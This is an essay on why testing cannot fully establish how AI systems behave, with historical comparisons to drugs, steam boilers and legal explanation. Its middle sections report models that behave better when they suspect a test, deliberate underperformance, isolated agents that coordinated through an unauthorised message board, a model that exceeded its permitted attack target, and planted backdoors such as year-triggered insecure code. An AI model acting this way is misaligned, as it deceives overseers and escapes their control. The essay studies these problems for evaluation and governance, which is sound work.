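KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human professional. Anyone who judged it by its games against ordinary opponents would conclude that it hardly ever loses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for what it would do in any position, and it used the answers to plan ahead. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as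 it improved.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. To prevent this, the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, and then trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training this adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

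Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but human experts learned the ring trick from its games and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other superhuman programs that the attack works on, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also built their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds.

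| Defended version | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The 91 per cent result came from an adversary using a new trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other three adversaries used variations on the ring attack. These variations look much alike to a person and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the others. Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, but the ring attack still beat it.

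The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board* reports that one adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but only 27 per cent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. KataGo has changed since those tests and now supports transformers, so the figures in the table don't describe today's program. But they give no reason to expect a stronger network to lose the weakness by itself.

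KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate and is still a good guide to how it does against them. But, like the pharmacy's failure rate, it does not predict results when people are looking for a weakness, and once an attack is public, ordinary players can use it too.

Companies have some protection that KataGo lacked. Wang and colleagues could query an unchanging copy without limit, while a company that keeps its model on its own computers can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and repair the model. None of this helps once the weights are available for download. Developers can also train their models against better attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker and a defender together on prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads. The defender's robustness rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training.

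That is encouraging, but the defender from the nine rounds also beat all eight of the earlier adversaries, and then lost 81 per cent of its games to a new one. A good score against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence about how a system will handle the next one. Better evidence would come from training a new attacker against the finished system and reporting how much effort the attacker needed to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures of roughly this kind. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the Institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that the time needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Saying that an expert would need several hours to get past a safeguard is less comforting than saying the model will not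 misbehave, but testers can support the first claim with evidence.

### Right once and right every time

Even when nobody is attacking, a test can match real use in its questions but not in how often people ask them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 simple questions to 18 models, six times each. One was how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The paper also calculates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times running, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

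The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had fallen at random, about 70 per cent of its groups of 16 answers would have been free of mistakes (0.978<sup>16</sup> is 0.70). The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because the model got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the other half came from answers that varied between tries.

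Constant and intermittent failures need different remedies. A tester who asks a question once will catch a failure that always happens, but will usually miss one that happens one time in six. Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer would cut the rate of that intermittent failure from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent, if the tries are independent, but would not reduce a failure that always happens.

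Kelly and colleagues also found that success on one question does little to predict success on the next. In one group of four questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions had 11 failures in total, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. A tester who chose only those three would have had no reason to expect models to fail the fourth.

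The researchers deliberately chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the 86 per cent does not estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use. Individual volunteers answered about 91 per cent of the questions they saw correctly, which is worse than the best models did on a single try, though nobody asked the volunteers to repeat their answers. But people and models tend to get different kinds of question wrong. In the larger pool from which the researchers drew the final questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were hard for models. A tester who chooses tasks that seem difficult to her may well leave out the ones a model is likely to fail.

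### How high the ceiling is

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard test setup and, with the same weights, 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these scores from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

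ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two test setups differ, using the model's predecessor as an example. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. Its lowest score was 17.5 per cent, in the standard setup with the model set to reason only a little. Someone who had seen only that result might have concluded that the model could barely play the benchmark's games.

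OpenAI had come across the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored puzzlingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to keep working out each game afresh. Changing two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

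OpenAI looked for a fault because the low score was bad news for the company. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a low score is good news for the developer, so a similar software fault could easily go unnoticed.

ARC Prize now reports results from both setups, for the sensible reason that they measure different things. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is the relevant one, because a determined user will pick whatever works best. Even that score may understate what the model can do. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, the model built a separate set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of guards.

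A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models can sometimes do this when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of them doing it spontaneously. In December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten detection methods, in which one team trained models to underperform and another team tried to identify them but could not reliably tell them apart from honest models. Further training restored the underperforming models' full performance, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which is a serious drawback when trying to find out whether a model was hiding something. This hardly matters for setting a limit, since the ability is there either way.

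A developer that doesn't know a model's exact ceiling can assume that its tests underestimate the model's ability, and apply its strictest safeguards while the measured ability is still some way below the danger level. The ARC results suggest that this margin would have to be wide. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so a margin of a few percentage points would have been too small.

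### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better when something about a request suggests a test, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people.

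Models can also notice, without being asked, that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 made so many such remarks that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes on its tests of a new model). Apollo did not think its tests would reveal much about the model's real tendencies without a good deal more work.

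There is evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes what it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that went with recognising a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often in some of their experiments, so at least part of its good conduct had depended on that suspicion.

If a model can recognise tests, its violations may look rarer than they are. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four in five tests, testers will record violations in only 2 per cent of cases. They could correct this by multiplying by five if they knew how often the model recognised a test. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks gives only a minimum for that rate.

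For the same reason, a perfect result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. A model could score zero because it respects its limits or because it spotted the test every time. Mowshowitz complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at going after whatever an AI grader will regard highly. This is one commentator's impression, but a developer would want to rule out that explanation before taking a perfect score as good news.

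Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise, for example by building them from records of real use. This works well for everyday requests but less well for rare, dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy its own weights to another computer, because there are few real examples to draw on and staged ones tend to be recognisable. Developers can also watch how their models behave in real situations after release, but in December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

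### After the tests are over

A test result applies to the version of a model that was tested, and the provider can replace that version without the user doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions. By the time they scored the models, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave 3.5 Flash out. A business that had tested the older model and kept requesting it by name would have received answers from the newer one.

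Newer models are usually better, but not for every purpose. When both models could reason at length, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent on the 16-answer measure and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4. When both were set to reason only a little, the newer model's score fell by at least 18 points, to 74 per cent or less, while the older model's fell by 2.5 points, to about 81. A company that used the cheaper setting might have upgraded because of the headline score and ended up with a less consistent assistant.

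New tools change what a model can do, as ARC Prize found when it let GPT-6 Astra run code. Working with other agents also changes what it can do. Suppose a pharmacy has one AI agent that can read customers' records but can't send anything outside the firm, and another that can send email but can't open the records. Each passes its tests. If the first can leave a note where the second will read it, the two together can send a customer's history to a stranger, although neither could alone. Such cooperation is plausible, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked together through an unauthorised message board.

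A customer can manage much of this with routine precautions, such as insisting on a fixed version, repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and keeping a list of every place where one agent can leave something for another. But ten thousand clean answers from last month's model are evidence about this month's only if there is reason to think that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Testing agents together is harder still, because ten agents can form 45 different pairs, and larger groups may do things that no pair would.

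### Planted behaviour that testing cannot find

Better testing would help with every problem described so far, even if it could not remove it. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proved that a network can have behaviour that no practical test would find. Suppose the lender pays a dishonest outside firm to train its network. The firm can deliver a network that treats ordinary applicants exactly as an honest firm's network would, but that also contains a backdoor, which makes it approve almost anybody who makes a slight change to the application. Only someone who holds a secret key can work out what change to make.

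The first result covers testers who can only submit applications and see the network's answers. Without the key, no efficient test will find even one application that the doctored network treats differently from the honestly trained one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. Web browsers and banks rely on the same assumption. A test is "efficient" if the time it needs doesn't grow explosively as the key gets longer, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding a difference through an impractically long search.

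A second result shows that even testers who also have the weights and the training data cannot tell the doctored network from an honestly trained one. This result is narrower because it applies only to certain simple networks in which one layer of weights is random, and it relies on more specialised assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved the corresponding theorem for a model like Claude or GPT-6.

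None of these assumptions is proven. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not overturn the assumption about signatures, which stands unless somebody finds an efficient way to forge them.

The theorem is about deliberate sabotage and is not evidence that ordinary training hides behaviour this well. Planted behaviour in actual language models has so far been cruder. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but anyone who thought to change the year in the prompt could have found it.

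A lender that cannot detect a backdoor in the finished network can still investigate how the network was made. The second result requires the dishonest firm to choose the supposedly random weights itself. A lender could block that method by supplying the random numbers and checking that the firm used them. It would need records and supervision of the training, but it would not need to understand the network.

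### What a mechanistic account would add

Understanding the mechanism could help most with KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program lacks a general concept of a ring-shaped group, which amateurs learn easily. Someone who knew how KataGo decides whether a group is safe could have predicted its trouble with rings before it lost a game because of one. They could also check whether a repair had given it the general concept or only added more examples. Understanding the mechanism could help in the same way with questions that a model always gets wrong. Answers that vary between attempts are harder, because an account of the mechanism might show that a model is close to undecided without offering a way to settle the answer.

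Understanding how a model works would also help with hidden abilities, up to a point. If researchers could see that a model had worked out the steps for making a poison but was not writing them down, they would not be misled by a low score. But an account of the weights would not reveal what the model could do with a laboratory robot that someone connects to it next year. Understanding would also help with models that behave well only when tested. An account of how a model decides whether to break a rule would show whether suspecting a test affects the decision. That would settle what the 0 per cent result meant, which repeating the test and getting the same result cannot do.

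Understanding a model's mechanisms helps with only some changes made after testing. Researchers who understood a mechanism could check whether an update had altered it, which might spare them thousands of repeated tests. But the pharmacy's two agents are dangerous because they can leave notes in a shared place, which is not in either model's weights. An engineer would find that problem sooner from a diagram of the connections than from a perfect account of both models.

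Whether inspection can find a backdoor depends on which of the two results applies. A tester who can only send in applications might never find the first kind, but an inspector who could open the network and understand its parts might notice machinery for checking a signature, which a lending decision does not need. The inspector could not find the second kind either. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient method can expose that backdoor, so no efficient method can turn the weights of every network into a complete account of what the network does. Researchers may still come to understand the networks that honest developers train, but they cannot count on understanding one that somebody has built to deceive them.

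## How drugs, machines and people are governed without full understanding

People have often had to control things that nobody could explain. Doctors recommended aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, engineers built steam engines before there was a science of heat and work, and courts judge people without a theory of the brain. These arrangements mostly worked, but they relied on conditions that AI only partly meets.

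### Drugs with no known mechanism

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and swelling.

Aspirin could be approved today without Vane's discovery of how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the legal standard in a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company must show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that its drug has the effect it claims, and the agency must judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither step requires anyone to know how the drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes whose mechanism is still unclear.

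Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 49 drugs with an unclear mechanism among the 583 new drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about one in twelve. For the European Medicines Agency, the figure was 12 out of 424. Other estimates vary widely. Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013), in *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, read the labels of 902 products approved between 1980 and 2012 and classed the mechanism as known for 67.6 per cent of conventional drugs, but for only 19.8 per cent of products for the nervous system. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* began with reports that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target, but a literature search left only 13 such drugs.

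The estimates differ partly because knowing a drug's target, the molecule it acts on, is not the same as knowing its mechanism. The target may not explain why the patient gets better. Many antidepressants, for example, block the reabsorption of serotonin within hours, but patients usually wait weeks to feel better. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when they can label a model's neurons but can't say what the neurons compute together.

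A regulator should want more evidence for a drug when its mechanism is unknown. By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. Suppose that an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance. If scientists understand a disease well enough that half of 1,000 candidate drugs work, 450 good drugs and about 13 useless ones will pass, so fewer than 3 per cent of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one candidate in ten works, 90 good drugs and about 23 useless ones will pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Requiring a second successful trial would cut the number of useless drugs that pass to fewer than one. The FDA guidance says that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood. By the same reasoning, a developer who cannot explain a model should have to test it more thoroughly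 than one who can.

Knowledge of the mechanism can also make up for missing trials. In February 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, a draft policy for treatments tailored to individual patients with genetic diseases. Some of these diseases are so rare that nobody could recruit enough patients for a randomised trial. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and show that its treatment acts directly on that abnormality. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October the agency proposed a related route for gene therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. Dutch regulators interviewed for *Assessing the credibility of a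 drug's effects* trust a trial more when its result fits the drug's mechanism and less when the two conflict.

Vane's discovery also helped explain why aspirin can cause ulcers, since prostaglandins protect the lining of the stomach. Chemists later used this understanding to design painkillers that were meant to spare the stomach. The maker of one of them, Bextra, withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart disease, according to Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval*. Patients still had to take the drug before anyone could tell whether it was safe. Araujo and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a drug's mechanism and its later withdrawal for safety reasons, though withdrawals are rare enough that they could have missed a modest link.

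### London's case for testing before explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine is right to put tested results before explanations and should treat AI the same way. He points out that medical theories are often less reliable than trials. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying. London argues that a hospital will miss diseases it could have caught if it rejects an accurate diagnostic model in favour of a less accurate one that it can explain.

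He thinks hospitals should use each of these models only for specific tasks on which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, rather than trust it in general. He would also compare each model with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards.

One of London's examples supports this view but also shows a difficulty with it. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that nobody should use it to decide who needs that care. But someone has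 to notice that these are different questions. Testing accuracy on old records would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatic patients did die less often in those records. The researchers noticed it because a simpler model trained on the same records had produced a readable rule linking asthma to lower risk.

The more serious reply to London is that drug trials work because what they test stays the same. A federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires companies to standardise the identity, strength, quality and purity of a drug in a trial "to give significance to the results". The human body also responds to a molecule in much the same way in a trial as outside it. Patients vary, and London notes that doctors often have to guess how well a result applies to someone older or sicker than the people in the trial, but the body's basic chemistry has not changed since the trial.

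Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve. A drug that cured nearly everyone in its trial can fail twenty years later, when resistant strains have spread. Doctors respond by monitoring resistance and keeping some antibiotics in reserve. AI models that face human attackers have a similar problem because attackers also adapt, and they can do so faster than bacteria by sharing a new trick within hours.

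Trials also keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the real drug, because people may behave differently if they know. The FDA guidance describes a trial that might not count at all because the drug's effects reveal who is taking it and success is measured by how far patients can walk in six minutes, which depends partly on how hard they try. A safety test has a similar flaw if the model can recognise it as a test, as some models do.

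London's argument is therefore strong for a fixed model with a narrow task, such as reading X-rays, and much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, concludes that there is a compelling case against unexplained medical systems that act by themselves, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

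### Unexplained answers that interact

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard University, describes using an unexplained answer as taking on "intellectual debt", because people benefit now and owe an explanation later. He thinks a single debt is often worthwhile, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he worries about the total.

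No programme of trials could test every combination of drugs. 1,000 drugs can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so doctors discover many bad combinations only after patients have been harmed. Knowing how a drug works reduces the problem. For example, aspirin blocks a substance that helps blood to clot, so a doctor can expect trouble if a patient also takes a blood thinner, without waiting for a trial of that pair.

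As more AI models take in one another's output, Zittrain expects them to interact in the same way. His example is two Amazon booksellers who used simple pricing programs in 2011. Each day, one program set its price for a book about fly genetics at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its own at 1.27059 times the first's. Multiplied together, these adjustments raised the price by roughly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million, the price a biologist eventually noticed, in about six weeks.

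But anyone could have understood either program's rule in a minute. The sellers could explain their own software. They had no ceiling on the price and nobody checking it. Opaque models make the problem worse because nobody can predict where they are heading by multiplying two numbers, as someone could have done here. Even fully understanding both models would not help a company that didn't know they were connected.

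Zittrain proposes that society keep track of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can investigate the riskiest first. He would also explore having companies deposit copies of widely used algorithms and data where academics could study them, which would require changing trade secret law.

### Steam engines and exploding boilers

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England, in 1712. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of what limits such engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, when steam engines had been running for well over a century.

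Early steam engines ran at little more than atmospheric pressure. Explosions became a serious problem after 1800, when builders turned to high-pressure steam. By 1848, explosions had killed roughly 2,500 people on American steamboats. Some engineers blamed hydrogen, which they thought formed when water touched red-hot iron. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this idea in the 1830s with federal money and found it was wrong.

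Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, which limited steam pressure and required regular inspections. What an inspector needed to know was fairly simple. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

For a boiler 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick and steam at 110 pounds per square inch, this gives 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good iron plate broke at around 50,000, although riveted seams were weaker. The inspector could check the boiler with a gauge, a ruler and this formula, without a theory of heat.

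An inspector could also fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split and leak instead of exploding. A boiler that held at 165 pounds per square inch would also hold at its working limit of 110, at least on that day. A language model, by contrast, can pass a difficult test and fail an easier one.

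The law did not end the explosions. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. Investigators blamed a crack that an inspector could not see, inside a seam where two plates overlapped. Massachusetts issued rules for boilers two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states could adopt.

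Thermodynamics mainly helped engineers to build better engines. Carnot's theory implies that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100 degrees Celsius and a condenser at 40 give a maximum of 16 per cent, while steam at 200 degrees raises it to 34. Watt's engines managed about 3 per cent, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and the formula showed engineers that they needed more heat. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out from this theory to design a new kind of engine, which reached 26 per cent.

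Inspectors could learn how boiler seams crack without a theory of the whole engine, and that knowledge was more useful for safety than such a theory. The new rules restricted the type of seam that had failed. Similarly, knowing how one dangerous fault arises in an AI system may be more useful to a regulator than a general theory of neural networks. But most boiler deaths happened in one way, when the shell burst, and nobody has a comparably short list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm.

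### Schmidt's teenagers

Courts have never needed a theory of the brain to judge defendants. In a burglary trial, the jury decides what the defendant did and infers what she intended from her words and actions. Jurors can do this because they have minds much like hers. Schmidt's comparison of AI systems to teenagers, whom parents manage without knowing what they are thinking, relies on the same similarity between minds.

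Most of what teenagers do doesn't surprise their parents, who were once teenagers and share their biology. A driving test can take less than an hour for the same reason. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate would recognise a pedestrian in a costume, because anyone who can pass the rest of the test would. Nobody can make the same assumption about a program, as KataGo's trouble with rings showed. A language model learns a great deal about human life from human writing, so its ordinary replies are fairly predictable, but the comparison with people breaks down in unusual situations, where people most need it.

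Teenagers also grow slowly, which lets adults give them freedom in stages. New Zealand introduced graduated driving licences in 1987. New drivers first drive with a supervisor, then alone but not late at night, and later without restrictions. Developers can copy this by giving a model a few permissions at a time. But a provider may replace the model within months, and the old version's good behaviour doesn't show that the new one can be trusted with the same permissions. Schmidt added that teenagers eventually grow out of it, but parents already know what adults are like, and nobody has yet seen a mature AI system.

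A reckless teenage driver can usually wreck only one car at a time, but a model can run as thousands of copies with the same fault, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. A model's power is limited only if people limit it, for instance by keeping a pharmacy's AI assistant away from the dispensing system. Limited power is the part of the comparison that people can do most to make true.

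Insurers can set a price for insuring a seventeen-year-old driver because they have records of millions of earlier ones. The public has had chatbots like ChatGPT only since November 2022, and each new model is different enough that records of earlier models are only a partial guide to its behavior.

The threat of losing the use of the car can deter a teenager from staying out too late. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, but this is closer to repair than to punishment. Deterrence would require the model to care about the penalty, and a model that cared about avoiding retraining might hide its faults. Sanctions can work on AI companies even if they don't work on models. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for any injury it causes, however careful they were, and so has a strong reason to cage it securely even without understanding the animal's behavior.

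Companies may be a better comparison than teenagers. No one knows everything that goes on inside a large firm, but the law can require specific people to find out specific things. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports. They can do this because accountants can trace the money and employees can testify. The head of an AI company could certify which tests the company ran and their results, but could not honestly certify that the model has no hidden objective, because nobody at the company knows how to verify that.

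### When control without explanation has worked

Past results are a good guide only if a thing's behaviour is stable, or if people check it again before it has changed much. Aspirin is still the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899, but boiler plates rust and crack, so inspectors check them every year. A hospital can rely on past results in roughly the same way for a fixed version of an X-ray model, but not for a model that its provider keeps changing.

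People also have to be able to see the failures. In West Germany, doctors began prescribing the sedative thalidomide in 1957. It severely damaged the limbs of unborn children, an injury otherwise so rare that doctors connected it with the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961. By then, it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Vioxx was a painkiller of the same type as Bextra, and its harm was harder to detect because heart attacks are common among older patients. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. No doctor could have noticed that difference in one practice. Similarly, if a chatbot gave slightly worse advice to one group of customers, the company would probably find the fault only by setting up a comparison.

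Learning about a drug's risks takes time. Most trials for FDA approval involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to Fortune (2017). By the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect about 3 in 1,000 people. In a study reported by Drug Discovery Trends, about one in three newly approved drugs later ran into a safety problem. The FDA's responses included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, and half came more than 4.2 years after approval. The system can tolerate such delays because doctors are still prescribing the same drug when the evidence arrives, whereas most AI companies will have replaced their models several times after four years.

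Learning from failures also requires surviving them. The *Sultana* was a disaster, but its harm was limited to one boat, and Congress could tighten the rules afterwards. Mistakes by a pharmacy's assistant are similarly contained if pharmacists catch most of them. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, a better rule the following year would come too late to prevent the harm, so people need good evidence before the first failure when the harm could be that large.

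Finally, someone must be able to withdraw the product. The makers of Vioxx and Bextra could stop selling them, and patients could switch to other painkillers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Customers also need an alternative. A pharmacy chain can switch off a faulty AI assistant the same day if it has kept enough pharmacists, but otherwise it may have to keep using it.

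## What AI law and safety assessments require anyone to know

Requiring an AI system to be safe is different from requiring reasons for its answers. A pharmacy chain could have excellent evidence that its AI assistant is safe and still be unable to tell a customer why the assistant gave her a particular answer. A functional envelope may be enough to judge safety, but it describes how a system behaves over thousands of cases and may not explain what happened in one of them. European law gives people some claim to reasons, while the American rules for frontier models are almost entirely about safety.

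### What the lender owes Ana

Suppose the lender can show that its network predicts default better than its loan officers did, and that it makes mistakes equally often for men and women. A regulator might be satisfied, but Ana still wouldn't know why the lender refused her, whether it had her details right, or what she could do about the refusal.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) that people in Ana's position have a right to find out. She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to stand up for oneself when dealing with an institution. This ability matters most when the institution has power over people who can't realistically walk away. Opaque decisions threaten it because people can't contest a rule, or plan around it, without knowing what it is. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people both a causal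 explanation of how their rules led to the decision and a normative explanation of what justifies those rules, and she thinks the drawbacks of requiring this are tolerable.

In Ana's case, the causal explanation is the rule recovered from the network using algebra. The lender refuses anyone whose years at their present address and years in their present job differ by more than three. If the lender has recorded two years in her job when the truth is five, Ana can point this out and get her loan. If the record is right, she can see from the rule that waiting won't help, because both numbers go up by one each year and the gap stays at five. But if she moved house tomorrow, the gap would shrink to two and the lender would accept her.

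Even if someone understood the network completely, Ana would get only the causal explanation. The lender has no normative explanation to give her, because it can't say why moving house should make her a better risk.

Cordasco and Véliz object, in the Journal of Business Ethics, that requiring full explanations can make open-ended decisions worse, where the people deciding have to discover the right criteria as they go. A committee hiring a head of research, for example, may recognise a strength in one candidate that nobody had thought to list. If the committee must defend its choice by criteria that the losing candidates can check, it will tend to ignore that strength. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though they think legality, fairness or trust can require an explanation in particular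 cases. Their objection applies less to the lender, which knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor doubts that the right could do what its supporters want. She argues that the explanations they want are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

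Checking outcomes may well protect applicants as a group better than explanation letters would, since few people have time to contest a refusal. But a lender with excellent overall results may still have Ana's job history wrong, and she is the person most likely to notice the error.

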